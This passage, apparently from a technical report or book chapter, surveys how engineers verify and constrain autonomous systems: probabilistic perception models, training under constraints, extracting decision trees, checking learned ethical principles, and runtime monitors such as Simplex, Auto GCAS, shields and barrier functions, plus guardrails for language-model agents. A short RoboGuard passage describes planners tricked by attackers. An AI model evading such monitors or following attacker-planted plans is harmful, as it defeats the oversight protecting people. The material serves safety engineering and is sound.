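Another approach models the perception software's mistakes instead of the images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this in three stages. In the runway example, the first stage would be to collect data on how often the software estimates the aircraft's position correctly. If it is right in 960 of 1,000 images from one part of the runway, its true success rate there is probably between 95% and 97%. Repeating this for every position gives a model with a range for each probability. In the second stage, a probabilistic model checker uses the least favourable values in those ranges to calculate how likely the aircraft is to stay on the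 runway.

In the third stage, engineers collect fresh data at a new airport and calculate how likely it is that its probabilities fall within the old ranges. The result is a two-level claim, such as "we are 90% confident that the model fits this airport, and if it does, the aircraft stays on the runway at least 99% of the time". At an airport that looks very different, the confidence in the model falls, so engineers know not to rely on the 99% figure. Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated route-following task and on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill. Their check reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from altered ones.

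The model randomly draws a new environmental influence at each step. But mud on the lens would cause the same mistake in every image until someone cleaned it off, so engineers would have to add the mud to the model as a separate condition. Otherwise the calculation would greatly underestimate the probability of a long run of mistakes.

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that they need not prove anything about its learned component. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned component, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, which must be accurate whenever two of them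 are. For example, if the car ahead is 40 metres away and the radar reads 39.5 metres and the laser 40.6, the median is 39.5 when the camera reads 5 and 40.6 when it reads 200.

Vin and colleagues prove this and then use their simulated tests on the remaining conditions, such as heavy rain or a motorcycle ahead. With the same amount of computing, this gives a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at random. But the network matters most in those remaining conditions, where they have only test results. An aircraft that must recognise a person on the runway may also have no second sensor that can do so.

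### Training under constraints

Engineers can train a network to satisfy a requirement rather than only checking for it afterwards. For example, a robot might be required not to exceed 2 metres per second with a person nearby. During training, engineers can penalise the network in proportion to how far it exceeds this limit. The network will learn to stay within the limit in the situations it was trained on, but a penalty of zero on the training data doesn't show that it will do so in others. Engineers still have to verify the finished network for those.

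It is easier to prove that a learned program obeys a rule if engineers build the rule into its structure. If the last step of the program reduces any speed above 2 to 2 whenever a person is nearby, no training can make the program break the rule. Shielding applies the same idea to a system that is still learning, by blocking forbidden actions. This works when a short formula defines the forbidden outputs and the program can detect when a person is nearby.

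To follow a rule about sequence, such as "after an alarm, return to the charging point before doing anything else", a robot has to remember what has already happened. Engineers can translate such a rule into a small state machine that runs alongside the robot, and reward the robot when the state machine shows that the rule has been followed. In a small world with a finite number of states, a learning program that explores for long enough can find the behaviour most likely to satisfy the rule. A neural network in a large world is not guaranteed to find that behaviour, so engineers have to check the network after training.

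Training can also make that check faster. The network trains on whole sets of inputs instead of single examples, and the training program penalises bad worst-case bounds. In the ARCH-COMP comparison, two networks of the same size learned to steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

For images, this kind of training greatly reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs, with colour values from 0 to 255 for each pixel, into ten classes. A network trained for robustness to changes of up to 2 in each value classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could confirm robustness for 66%. With training for changes of up to 8, these figures fell to 57% and 35.5%. Ordinary training easily exceeds 90% accuracy on the same photographs.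 Losing this much accuracy is a poor trade-off for detecting people from an aircraft, but the training may be worthwhile for a controller with a few numerical inputs, where the loss can be much smaller.

### Replacing the network with rules

A network can also serve as a teacher. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used a trained network to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For a robot near people, part of a tree might read:

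```
Is a person within 5 metres?
  yes -> Is the speed above 2 metres per second?
           yes -> brake
           no  -> keep this speed
  no  -> accelerate
```

Each path through a decision tree covers a simple region of inputs and ends in one action, so a verifier can check a tree with 1,000 leaves in 1,000 steps. A network with only ten neurons that could each be on or off can require 1,024 cases. Someone reading the tree might also notice that one of its paths leads to accelerating towards a person 6 metres away.

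The researchers collected more examples where a wrong choice would hurt performance the most, so the tree learned those situations best. They proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. In these tasks, the trees performed as well as the networks they had learned from.

The proof applies to the tree, so the tree has to control the machine. If engineers verify the tree but install the network, even rare disagreements between the two matter. A network that makes ten decisions per second and agrees with the tree on 99.9% of them will disagree with it about once every 100 seconds.

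Trees work well in these games because the inputs are a few meaningful numbers, such as the position of a ball. A tree that took camera images as input would branch on the brightness of individual pixels, and nobody could judge whether those branches made sense. Extraction is therefore an option for the part of a system that makes decisions, but not for the part that handles perception.

### Checking learned ethics

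Ethical preferences usually concern a few meaningful features, so they are well suited to being expressed as rules. GenEth learns such rules directly from ethicists' judgements. Dennis and Fisher explain that it scores two actions on each ethical feature, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and checks the differences against a learned principle made of inequalities. It can then cite the relevant inequality to justify its choice.

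Engineers can check a learned decision principle for contradictions without knowing which dilemmas the system will face. Suppose a system has learned to prefer an action if it is at least 1 point better for safety or at least 2 points better for privacy. If action A is 1 point better for safety and action B is 2 points better for privacy, the system would have to prefer each to the other. A solver would find this contradiction immediately. The engineers could repair the principle by requiring that an action preferred for privacy be no worse for safety.

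The repaired principle also cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. In such a cycle, the differences in safety must add up to zero and none can be negative, so all three are zero. Each ranking would then need a 2-point gain in privacy, and those gains cannot add up to zero, as a cycle requires. The check would still reveal a gap, because the principle does not rank two equally safe actions when one is a single point better for privacy.

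A proof of this kind shows that the principle is consistent, but not that the ethicists were right or that their cases were typical. It also takes the scores as given, so if another component gives a humiliating action a good score for dignity, the principle will use that score.

Systems that learn by reinforcement often try to maximise a reward without having any written principle. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a logic that derives an agent's obligations from its expected rewards. In this logic, an agent ought to do something if all the options with the highest expected reward involve doing it. A model checker can then determine whether the agent has the obligations its designers intended.

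For example, suppose a delivery robot's expected reward is 8 for waiting for a pedestrian and 9 for squeezing past. According to the logic, it ought to squeeze past. If the designers intended an obligation to wait, the check fails, and they learn before using the robot that the reward is wrong. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also give a method for changing the robot's behaviour to meet the obligation.

"Ought" here depends only on the reward, so a robot whose reward favors cruelty ought to be cruel. The logic is better understood as a way to find out what behavior a reward actually encourages, which designers often misjudge. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas demonstrated their methods on small grid worlds and on finite models that approximate neural networks. As with an extracted tree, the result applies to the network only as far as the model matches it.

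### Which ethical requirements fit into X and Y?

Some ethical requirements are fairly easy to express in terms of X and Y. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a chatbot's duty to disclose that it is not human. A small network has to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. The researchers took a question such as "are you a robot?", generated variations with the same meaning, and converted each one into 30 numbers. X is the smallest box that contains all the variations, and Y is the output that classifies the user as asking this question.

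The proof covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence. It does not cover phrasings that fall outside the box, and it relies on an unverified language model to convert sentences into numbers. The chatbot must then answer truthfully, which is a separate requirement. Still, the property expresses a real duty in a form that a verifier can check, and it covers far more phrasings than anyone could test.

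Fairness requirements often compare two cases. The competition's older file format could not express such comparisons, but the format introduced in 2026 can, because it allows several copies of a network in one property. For example, an engineer could require that a car give a cyclist nearly the same space whether or not the cyclist is wearing a helmet. X would contain pairs of situations that differ only in the helmet, and Y would contain pairs of nearly equal distances.

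Other requirements need more than a network and two sets:

| Requirement | Can engineers write it as X and Y? |
|---|---|
| Stay below 2 m/s with a person within 5 metres | Yes, if the distance is an input |
| Give cyclists the same space with and without a helmet | Yes, with two copies of the network |
| Never run into a person | Only for the closed loop, with a model of how people move |
| Recognise every person in a camera image | No, because nobody can define X in pixels |
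| Do not use harm to one person as a means of helping another | No, because it depends on why the action works |
| Respect a patient's dignity | Only after someone has chosen a measurable substitute |

The harm-as-a-means requirement is hard to verify even though its wording is not vague. A network that steers the aircraft through runway lights produces the same outputs whether the lights were in the way or helped to slow the aircraft down. Lindner and colleagues can tell these cases apart because a planner's goal and actions are explicit. For a network, engineers would need a separate model of what each action causes, and the verdict would apply to that model rather than to the network.

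## Limiting unverified components while the system runs

Engineers who cannot prove that a neural network or a planner will always behave well can still limit what it can do. In runtime assurance, a monitor between the unverified component and the machine passes on most commands unchanged and overrides any that could take the machine out of a safe region. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that the monitor does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can retrain a network without repeating the safety proof. They also warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

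### Always keeping a way out

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simple verified fallback, and a monitor that decides which of them is in control. In each control period:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after that action.
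3. The monitor tests whether the fallback could keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.
5. The fallback stays in control until the machine is well inside the safe region.

Suppose a car is driving towards an obstacle and the fallback is to brake. If the brakes take t seconds to respond and then slow the car at a metres per second squared, the stopping distance from speed v is:

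d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car covers 3 metres before the brakes respond and 22.5 metres while braking, so d is 25.5 metres.

Now suppose the obstacle is 27.5 metres away and a learned controller issues a command every tenth of a second. If the command is to hold speed, the car will be 26 metres from the obstacle when the next command is due and could still stop in time, so the monitor allows it. If the command is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car will be 25.99 metres away, moving at 15.2 metres per second, and would need 26.14 metres to stop. The monitor rejects this command and brakes, and the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle.

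A monitor that waited for the car to hit the obstacle before counting the rule as broken would intervene too late, because a car that is 5 metres away and cannot stop is still obeying the rule. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that obey the rule now from the smaller set in which the machine can keep obeying it.

The safety proof requires no information about the learned controller. If the car starts in a state from which the fallback works, every action the monitor allows leads to another such state, and so does the fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this argument. The monitor must never approve an unsafe action, and the fallback must work from every state in the safe region and keep the car there. The car must also stay within the conditions for which engineers verified the monitor. There are many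 such conditions, including working brakes.

If the monitor returned control to the unverified controller right at the edge of the safe region, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for an upright pendulum, which falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Their monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should recover. The fallback takes over from a neural network at 1, and the network gets control back only when the index is below 0.1.

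Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction in step 2, so their monitor tests only the current state and the proof no longer holds. They acknowledge that one bad command could then put the pendulum in a state it can't recover from. They accepted this risk because computing time was short and their estimate of the safe region was cautious, and no such failure occurred in their experiments.

### Saving pilots from the ground

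The most convincing evidence from real use comes from fighter aircraft. American F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014, and NASA dates its introduction on the F-35 to late 2019. The pilot is the unverified controller in this case. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

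In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by May 2021, according to Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021).

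These saves are hard to attribute to anything but the system, since an unconscious pilot cannot pull up. However, the count does not give a success rate, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any times it intervened needlessly. The task also suits runtime assurance unusually well. The ground does not move, engineers can store its shape in a map, and pulling up is nearly always the right response, whereas drivers have no single manoeuvre that is right so often.

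### A delivery robot that left its path

Auto GCAS relies on a good model of how an F-16 flies. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a model leaves something out. The paper's wheeled robot has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, as if delivering parcels along a pavement. It has two fallbacks. The slower one can recover from more positions, and the faster one gets back to the path sooner. The monitor can start a recovery with the slower fallback and finish it with the faster one.

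The researchers first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the safe region. They ran 1,000 simulations of each configuration and reversed the controller's steering for three seconds in every run. Looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.99 metres of the path.

They then drove the real robot around circles of three sizes and injected faults at random. These are the combined results with both fallbacks available:

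| How far ahead the monitor looked | Times a fallback took over | Safety violations | Greatest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 12 | 8 | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 16 | 9 | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 43 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 24 | 0 | 0.6 m |

The setting that worked in every simulated run let the real robot stray almost 11 metres. The equations ignored effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Having the monitor look further ahead compensated for this by making it intervene earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found how far ahead it should look by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover the new setting. They suggest adding the missing effects to the equations instead.

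Their final test used a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a human operator. With the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of an outdoor path in three runs, and the monitor intervened about once per run. Three runs provide little evidence about rare failures. The method does take little computing time. In the circle tests, the monitor's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

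### Shields and barrier functions

Some rules concern sequences of events, and braking cannot enforce them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) shows how to generate a monitor, called a shield, automatically from a temporal-logic formula and a model of what the environment can do. One of its examples is controlling the level in a water tank.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve can raise the level by up to 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The rule against overflowing is:

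□(level ≤ 100)

If the tank contains 95 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could contain 101 litres three seconds later. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 94 litres.

A program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which every available action could lead to a marked one. It repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state.

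The program does not need the probability of each event, but its model must include everything the environment could do. If the valve could add 3 litres per second but the model assumed less, the shield would let the controller open it at 94 litres and the tank could overflow. The model must also have few enough states to search, which rules out most camera images.

A control barrier function works better for continuous movement. Engineers choose a function h that measures the remaining safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

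dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero. The constant α controls how quickly the machine may approach the edge. For the car, ignoring the delay in the brakes, h can be the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, which is D − v²/(2a) for an obstacle D metres away. With α equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes a limit on the car's acceleration u:

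u ≤ a(h/v − 1)

At 15 metres per second, with brakes that can manage 5 metres per second squared, this gives:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5 m | 30 m | accelerating at up to 5 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | holding the same speed, but no acceleration |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 22.5 m | 0 m | only full braking |

The filter selects the permitted command closest to the controller's command, so it slows the car gradually, whereas a Simplex monitor does not intervene until hard braking is necessary. But engineers must know the equations of motion and find an h for which some available command always satisfies the condition. Jäger and colleagues describe finding such an h as an open problem for many machines with complicated dynamics and limited controls. They also note that the filter's calculation may have no solution when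 constraints conflict, or may not finish in time.

### Monitors for ethical rules

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues sought a general method for checking ethics while a machine runs, because they found existing approaches either too abstract or tied to a particular robot.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a more general monitor in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They tested it on the video game Pac-Man, in which a player can earn extra points by eating ghosts. A learned program ranks the possible moves by predicted points. The monitor translates the state of the game and a set of written norms into logic, and a theorem prover determines which moves comply. The program then makes the highest-ranked compliant move.

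One norm made Pac-Man "vegan" by forbidding it to eat ghosts. The supervised program ate very few ghosts and still won most of its games. It could not always avoid eating them, and when no move complies with the norms, the supervisor looks for the least serious violation. Engineers can change the norms without retraining the program, which is an advantage over building ethics into its rewards.

Like the consequence engine, the supervisor checks only the next move, so Pac-Man can end up in a corner where every exit breaks a norm. A shield would block the move that leads into the corner, but its designers would have to know everything the ghosts might do.

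NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is closer to the unmanned aircraft case. It grew out of Auto GCAS and has a separate monitor for each hazard, such as one for the ground and another for other aircraft. NASA said it wanted to give predictable software authority over the learned parts so that regulators could certify those parts to a lower standard. Mark Skoog, who led the work, told Aviation Week that one monitor covering all hazards would be as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system.

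However, separate monitors can require conflicting manoeuvres. The ground monitor may steer away from a mountain and towards another aircraft, while the traffic monitor would steer the opposite way. Each monitor therefore estimates how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control, and a component called the "moral compass" gives control to the one that predicts the worst consequences. The weights come from replaceable "rules of behavior", so an aircraft could follow one set in the desert and a stricter set with noise limits over a city. Skoog emphasised that the architecture does not dictate the weights.

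Suppose EVAA controlled the aircraft with failed brakes and used Ethan's ranks as its weights. The monitor for manned aircraft would report a 4, the one for people a 3, and the one for airport hardware a 2. The manned-aircraft monitor would get control, and its only task is to avoid the manned aircraft. Turning right would achieve that just as well as turning left, but it would take the aircraft towards the member of staff. The moral compass, as Skoog describes it, ranks hazards, whereas Ethan ranks plans. Engineers could fix this by checking the winning monitor's possible manoeuvres against the hazards the other monitors track. A NASA diagram of EVAA's second phase includes a component for selecting manoeuvres, which may do this.

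NASA's early flight tests of EVAA included conflicts between monitors, and the hazards included a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. According to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the pandemic then forced the team to replace flight tests with simulators in different places. Norris and Warwick, in *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft*, describe plans to fly EVAA on two unmanned aircraft, and Warwick, in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software*, reports that several other agencies received the software. The planned flights and the sharing of the software are evidence of interest in the design, but they do not show how often the moral compass chooses well.

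### Rules over learned drivers and language models

The car industry uses similar checks on learned planners. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published its version in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). Its rule for following another car extends the stopping-distance formula. The car behind may accelerate during its response time t before it brakes, and the car in front may brake hard without warning:

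d = v₁t + ½ct² + (v₁ + ct)²/(2a) − v₂²/(2b)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, c is its greatest acceleration, and a is the braking it can reliably achieve. The speed of the car in front is v₂, and b is the hardest it might brake. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with t at 0.2 seconds and c, a and b at 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 12.7 metres. If the car in front might brake at 10 instead of 8, the gap rises to 15.5 metres.

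If the gap is too small, the car must brake, whatever its planner proposes. Like the online check of other drivers' lawful movements, this rule guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, provided the assumptions hold. A designer who chooses 8 over 10 accepts more risk to get smoother traffic.

Other companies have described comparable designs in less detail. NVIDIA's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety stack alongside a learned one that drives from sensor data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes onboard software that validates the paths its learned models generate. Such descriptions are weak evidence about how well the checks work, because they omit the rules and the frequency of interventions.

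Language-model agents need different rules, because their actions include running commands and editing files. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, lets developers write rules with a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. For example, a rule might apply when the agent is about to delete files, check whether they lie outside the project folder, and if so, require the program to ask the user first. Such rules resemble a BDI agent's stored plans, which have a trigger, guard and body, and engineers can test them in the same way.

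In its developers' tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by programs that write and run code, and every hazardous action in a set of household-robot tasks. Rules that a language model wrote for household robots caught only about 71% of the risky cases. The checking mechanism was the same, so a reliable monitor is of limited use if its rules are incomplete.

RoboGuard (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) is designed for robots whose plans come from a language model that an attacker may have tricked. A second language model, which the attacker cannot reach, translates general safety rules into temporal logic formulas for the robot's surroundings. For example, it might turn "do not block exits" into a formula about a particular door. A conventional program then checks the plan against these formulas and changes it if it violates them. Ravichandran and colleagues report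 that this reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to under 3%. The conventional program can guarantee that a plan satisfies the formulas, but if the second model picks the wrong door, the robot will follow the wrong rule.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a commercial system in which learned models propose actions and symbolic rules can refuse them. They claim that, in a test of the system with and without its symbolic layer, the layer added 13 points of "boundary-layer capture", which concerns how well an airflow simulation resolves the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's surface. This result, which comes from the product's own developers, suggests that the rules improved simulations, but missing detail in a simulation is a very different failure from a robot injuring someone.

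### Noticing that the model is wrong

The monitors described so far all rely on a model, and Jäger and colleagues' robot shows how far a real machine can depart from its model. Engineers can add a monitor that checks the model by comparing its predictions with sensor measurements. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method generates such monitors from the verified model, so that the checks cover the assumptions in the proof.

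Suppose the car's safe region assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared. Once the brakes take hold, the car should lose 1 metre per second of speed every 0.2 seconds. If it loses only 0.4, its real deceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and stopping from 15 metres per second takes about 59 metres instead of 25.5. The monitor can detect the weak braking almost immediately, but the car still can't stop before an obstacle 26 metres away.

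The discovery is far more useful if it comes early. If the car had detected its weak brakes at the previous junction, it could have recalculated its safe region and found that it had to drive at no more than about 9.7 metres per second to stop within 25.5 metres. The appropriate response depends on which assumption fails. For example, if a vehicle in a platoon takes longer to adjust its spacing than the verified model allows, it could refuse to let other vehicles join.

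These monitors can check only assumptions that someone has written down and that a sensor can measure. They can easily detect an unexpected wheel speed, but detecting that someone near the car is unaccounted for, as in the Cruise crash, is much harder.

### When there is no safe fallback

Without brakes, the deceleration a is zero and the stopping distance is infinite. A simple Simplex monitor on the unmanned aircraft would reject every action, because none keeps the fallback available, and would switch to the fallback anyway. The verified fallback would apply brakes that do not work, and the aircraft would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, even if a learned planner had proposed turning left.

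The guarantee from Bansal and colleagues does not cover brake failure, a situation in which Ethan's designers expected to need a planner. Such exclusions are normal in proofs, and the guarantee still benefits cars with working brakes.

One option is to provide more fallbacks. An aircraft might use reverse thrust or steer onto the grass, and NASA's work on small unmanned aircraft included a system for forced landings. Jäger and colleagues' monitor allows a command if any of its fallbacks could recover from the result. But each fallback must be separately proven to work for the failure it is meant to handle, and reverse thrust doesn't help if the engines have also failed.

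Another response is to act while a fallback still exists. An aircraft that has just landed can often take off again if it has enough speed and runway left. A monitor could track the last point at which takeoff is possible and require evidence of working brakes before the aircraft passes it. The choice on the runway would then arise less often, because the aircraft would commit to stopping only when there was evidence that its brakes worked.

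Trying to generate a shield can reveal the problem even earlier, before the first flight. If engineers model the manned aircraft, the member of staff, the lights and brakes that could fail at any moment, the program that generates the shield will report that no shield exists. This tells the engineers that some failures leave the aircraft with no harmless option, so they can change the runway rules or add a second braking system.

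If all of these safeguards fail, the system still has to choose among harmful actions. It can use a ranking like Ethan's or a supervisor that looks for the least serious violation, but both act only after the aircraft has left the safe region, so neither can keep it there.

### When the monitor sees the same thing

A monitor needs the positions of obstacles. If it gets them from the network it is supposed to check, its calculation will also omit any pedestrian the network misses.

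Designers usually respond by giving the monitor its own perception. Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover whose monitor used only laser measurements and ran in a separate part of the computer. It limited the rover's speed near obstacles and stopped the rover if it got too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swayed between the walls but finished the course. The researchers had kept the monitor's zones at the rover's sides small to avoid needless stops in a narrow corridor. They justified this partly by the network's usual speed limit, but the attack had removed that limit, so the successful run is less reassuring than it looks.

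Bansal and colleagues use a simple laser-based detector with a proven range. It detects any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants depend on the sensor and its settings. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the detector would find a child 1 metre tall at up to 45 metres, but would find a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 10 metres. With the braking figures used above, the car could drive at 20 metres per second and still stop for the child, but would have to stay below about 9 metres per second to stop for the person on the ground. The guarantee therefore depends on which obstacles the designers include.

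Independent perception would have helped only partly in the Cruise crash. A laser detector might have prompted the car to brake when the pedestrian landed in its lane, but it would not have detected her underneath the car. Bansal and colleagues also assume that obstacles stay still or move away, so their proof does not cover a pedestrian who crosses the road or is thrown into it by another car.

### The price of caution

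A monitor that stops the car for every obstacle its detector finds will often stop unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator, in clear weather and without other traffic. To remove the learned driver's response to an obstacle, they replayed the commands it had given on an empty road. They ran each combination of driver and obstacle ten times.

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver hit it every time. Adding the monitor prevented every collision, but the car stopped and did not move again. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the learned driver finished all ten runs without a collision, but the monitored car finished only one because the monitor could not determine which lane the obstacle was in.

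Bansal and colleagues then let the monitor use the learned driver's estimate of the lane markings. When an obstacle was in the next lane, the monitor now released the throttle instead of braking. The car still had no collisions and finished seven of the ten runs, but it took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

They also changed the monitor so that when it rejects an action, it sends the planner the violated constraint and allows one more proposal instead of taking over at once. The monitor checks the second proposal as strictly as the first, so the guarantee still holds as long as the exchange is fast enough. In a separate simulation, the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane.

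Using the learned lane markings is riskier. Safety engineers normally keep such information out of a monitor because a mistake in it could disable the check. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other's output. Their guarantee then still holds if only the obstacle detector fails.

If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the original monitor is safer than the one that uses lane markings. Suppose that a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action 10% of the time, an undetected obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane error disables the monitor that uses lane markings 20% of the time. When both faults occur, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a 10% chance of an unsafe action with the original monitor, 19% with the one that uses lane markings and 55% with no monitor. They consider the added risk of using lane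 markings acceptable because a car that misjudges its lane is already dangerous.

That seems reasonable if both faults are rarely present together. But two detectors that don't use each other's output can still fail for the same reason. These two use the same cameras and laser sensor, and heavy snow can hide the lane markings and the obstacle at once. The extra risk is therefore likely to be concentrated in bad conditions, when the car most needs its monitor.

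Excessive caution can also harm other people, as with Waymo's stalled cars during the San Francisco power cut. A monitor that treats stopping as safe everywhere doesn't account for a stopped car blocking an ambulance. Engineers can add a rule against blocking ambulances, but that rule may conflict with another, so the monitor needs a ranking to choose between them.

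## Joining the evidence into a case for approval

By this stage, the unmanned aircraft's engineers could have test results for its camera software, a validator for its plans, a proof about the agent that ranks those plans, and a monitor that can override them. A regulator has to approve or refuse the aircraft as a whole, so someone has to work out what the combined evidence shows.

### A rover in four parts

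In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues recommend giving each component a contract and checking it by whichever method suits it. Their example is a planetary rover that inspects points of interest. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, had divided it into four components:

| Component | Job | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | finds obstacles | testing |
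| Planner | proposes routes to the next point | testing, simulation, formal methods |
| Plan reasoning agent | picks a route | testing, simulation, formal methods |
| Hardware interface | sends commands to the motors | testing, simulation |

Each contract has the form A(input) → ◇G(output), so the guarantee G has to hold eventually whenever the assumption A does. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for joining two contracts:

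1. Show that each component meets its own contract.
2. Check that the first component's output is the second one's input.
3. Prove that the first component's guarantee implies the second one's assumption.
4. Conclude that if the first component's assumption holds, the second one's guarantee will eventually hold.

They apply this rule twice to a simpler rover with a detector, a planner and an agent. They prove the planner's contract with a theorem prover and verify the agent in the language Gwendolen. The detector may contain a learned component, so they would test it instead. They conclude that if the detector receives valid input, the agent will eventually return the shortest route to the goal.

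The third step is easy to get wrong. A map can omit real obstacles or show obstacles that do not exist. In Cardoso and colleagues' prose description, the detector guarantees that it reports every obstacle, which rules out omissions. The planner assumes that every reported obstacle is real, which rules out false obstacles. Neither statement implies the other, so the detector has to guarantee both. If it guaranteed only the first, it could mark every square except the rover's own as an obstacle and still meet its contract, and the planner would find no route.

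The agent's contract in the 2019 paper has a similar slip. It requires the chosen route to be strictly shorter than every other route. On a grid, going right and then up takes as many steps as going up and then right, so the agent often cannot meet the contract whichever route it picks. An attempted proof would probably reveal the problem, but testers who only watched the rover drive would see nothing wrong. Engineers can fix the contract by changing "strictly shorter than" to "no longer than".

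Contracts that only require a result "eventually" cause more trouble on a runway than among stationary rocks on another planet, because other aircraft move. Suppose the aircraft's camera software takes 0.2 seconds, its planner 1.5 seconds and its agent 0.1 seconds. By the time all three have finished, a manned aircraft crossing the runway at 10 metres per second will have moved 18 metres from where the camera recorded it. Every component has met its contract, but the route avoids the other aircraft's old position. The contracts for such a system need deadlines, and the planner needs predicted positions for other aircraft.

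Engineers also have to decide how closely the verified model should match the real component. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier inspection rover. One tool let them verify its planner, but only on grids of up to 4 by 4 squares. A theorem prover covered grids of any size, but only for a simplified planner, so neither result alone shows that the actual planner works on a large grid.

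### How errors pass along the chain

Tests of a learned detector give a probability that its output is correct, and that probability limits the reliability of everything that depends on the detector. Suppose a planner proposes three routes for the aircraft with failed brakes, and the label on each route is correct with probability 0.99. If errors in the labels are independent, all three are correct with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97. So in about one case in 34, the agent compares plans using at least one false label, and the proof that it ranks plans correctly cannot reduce that rate.

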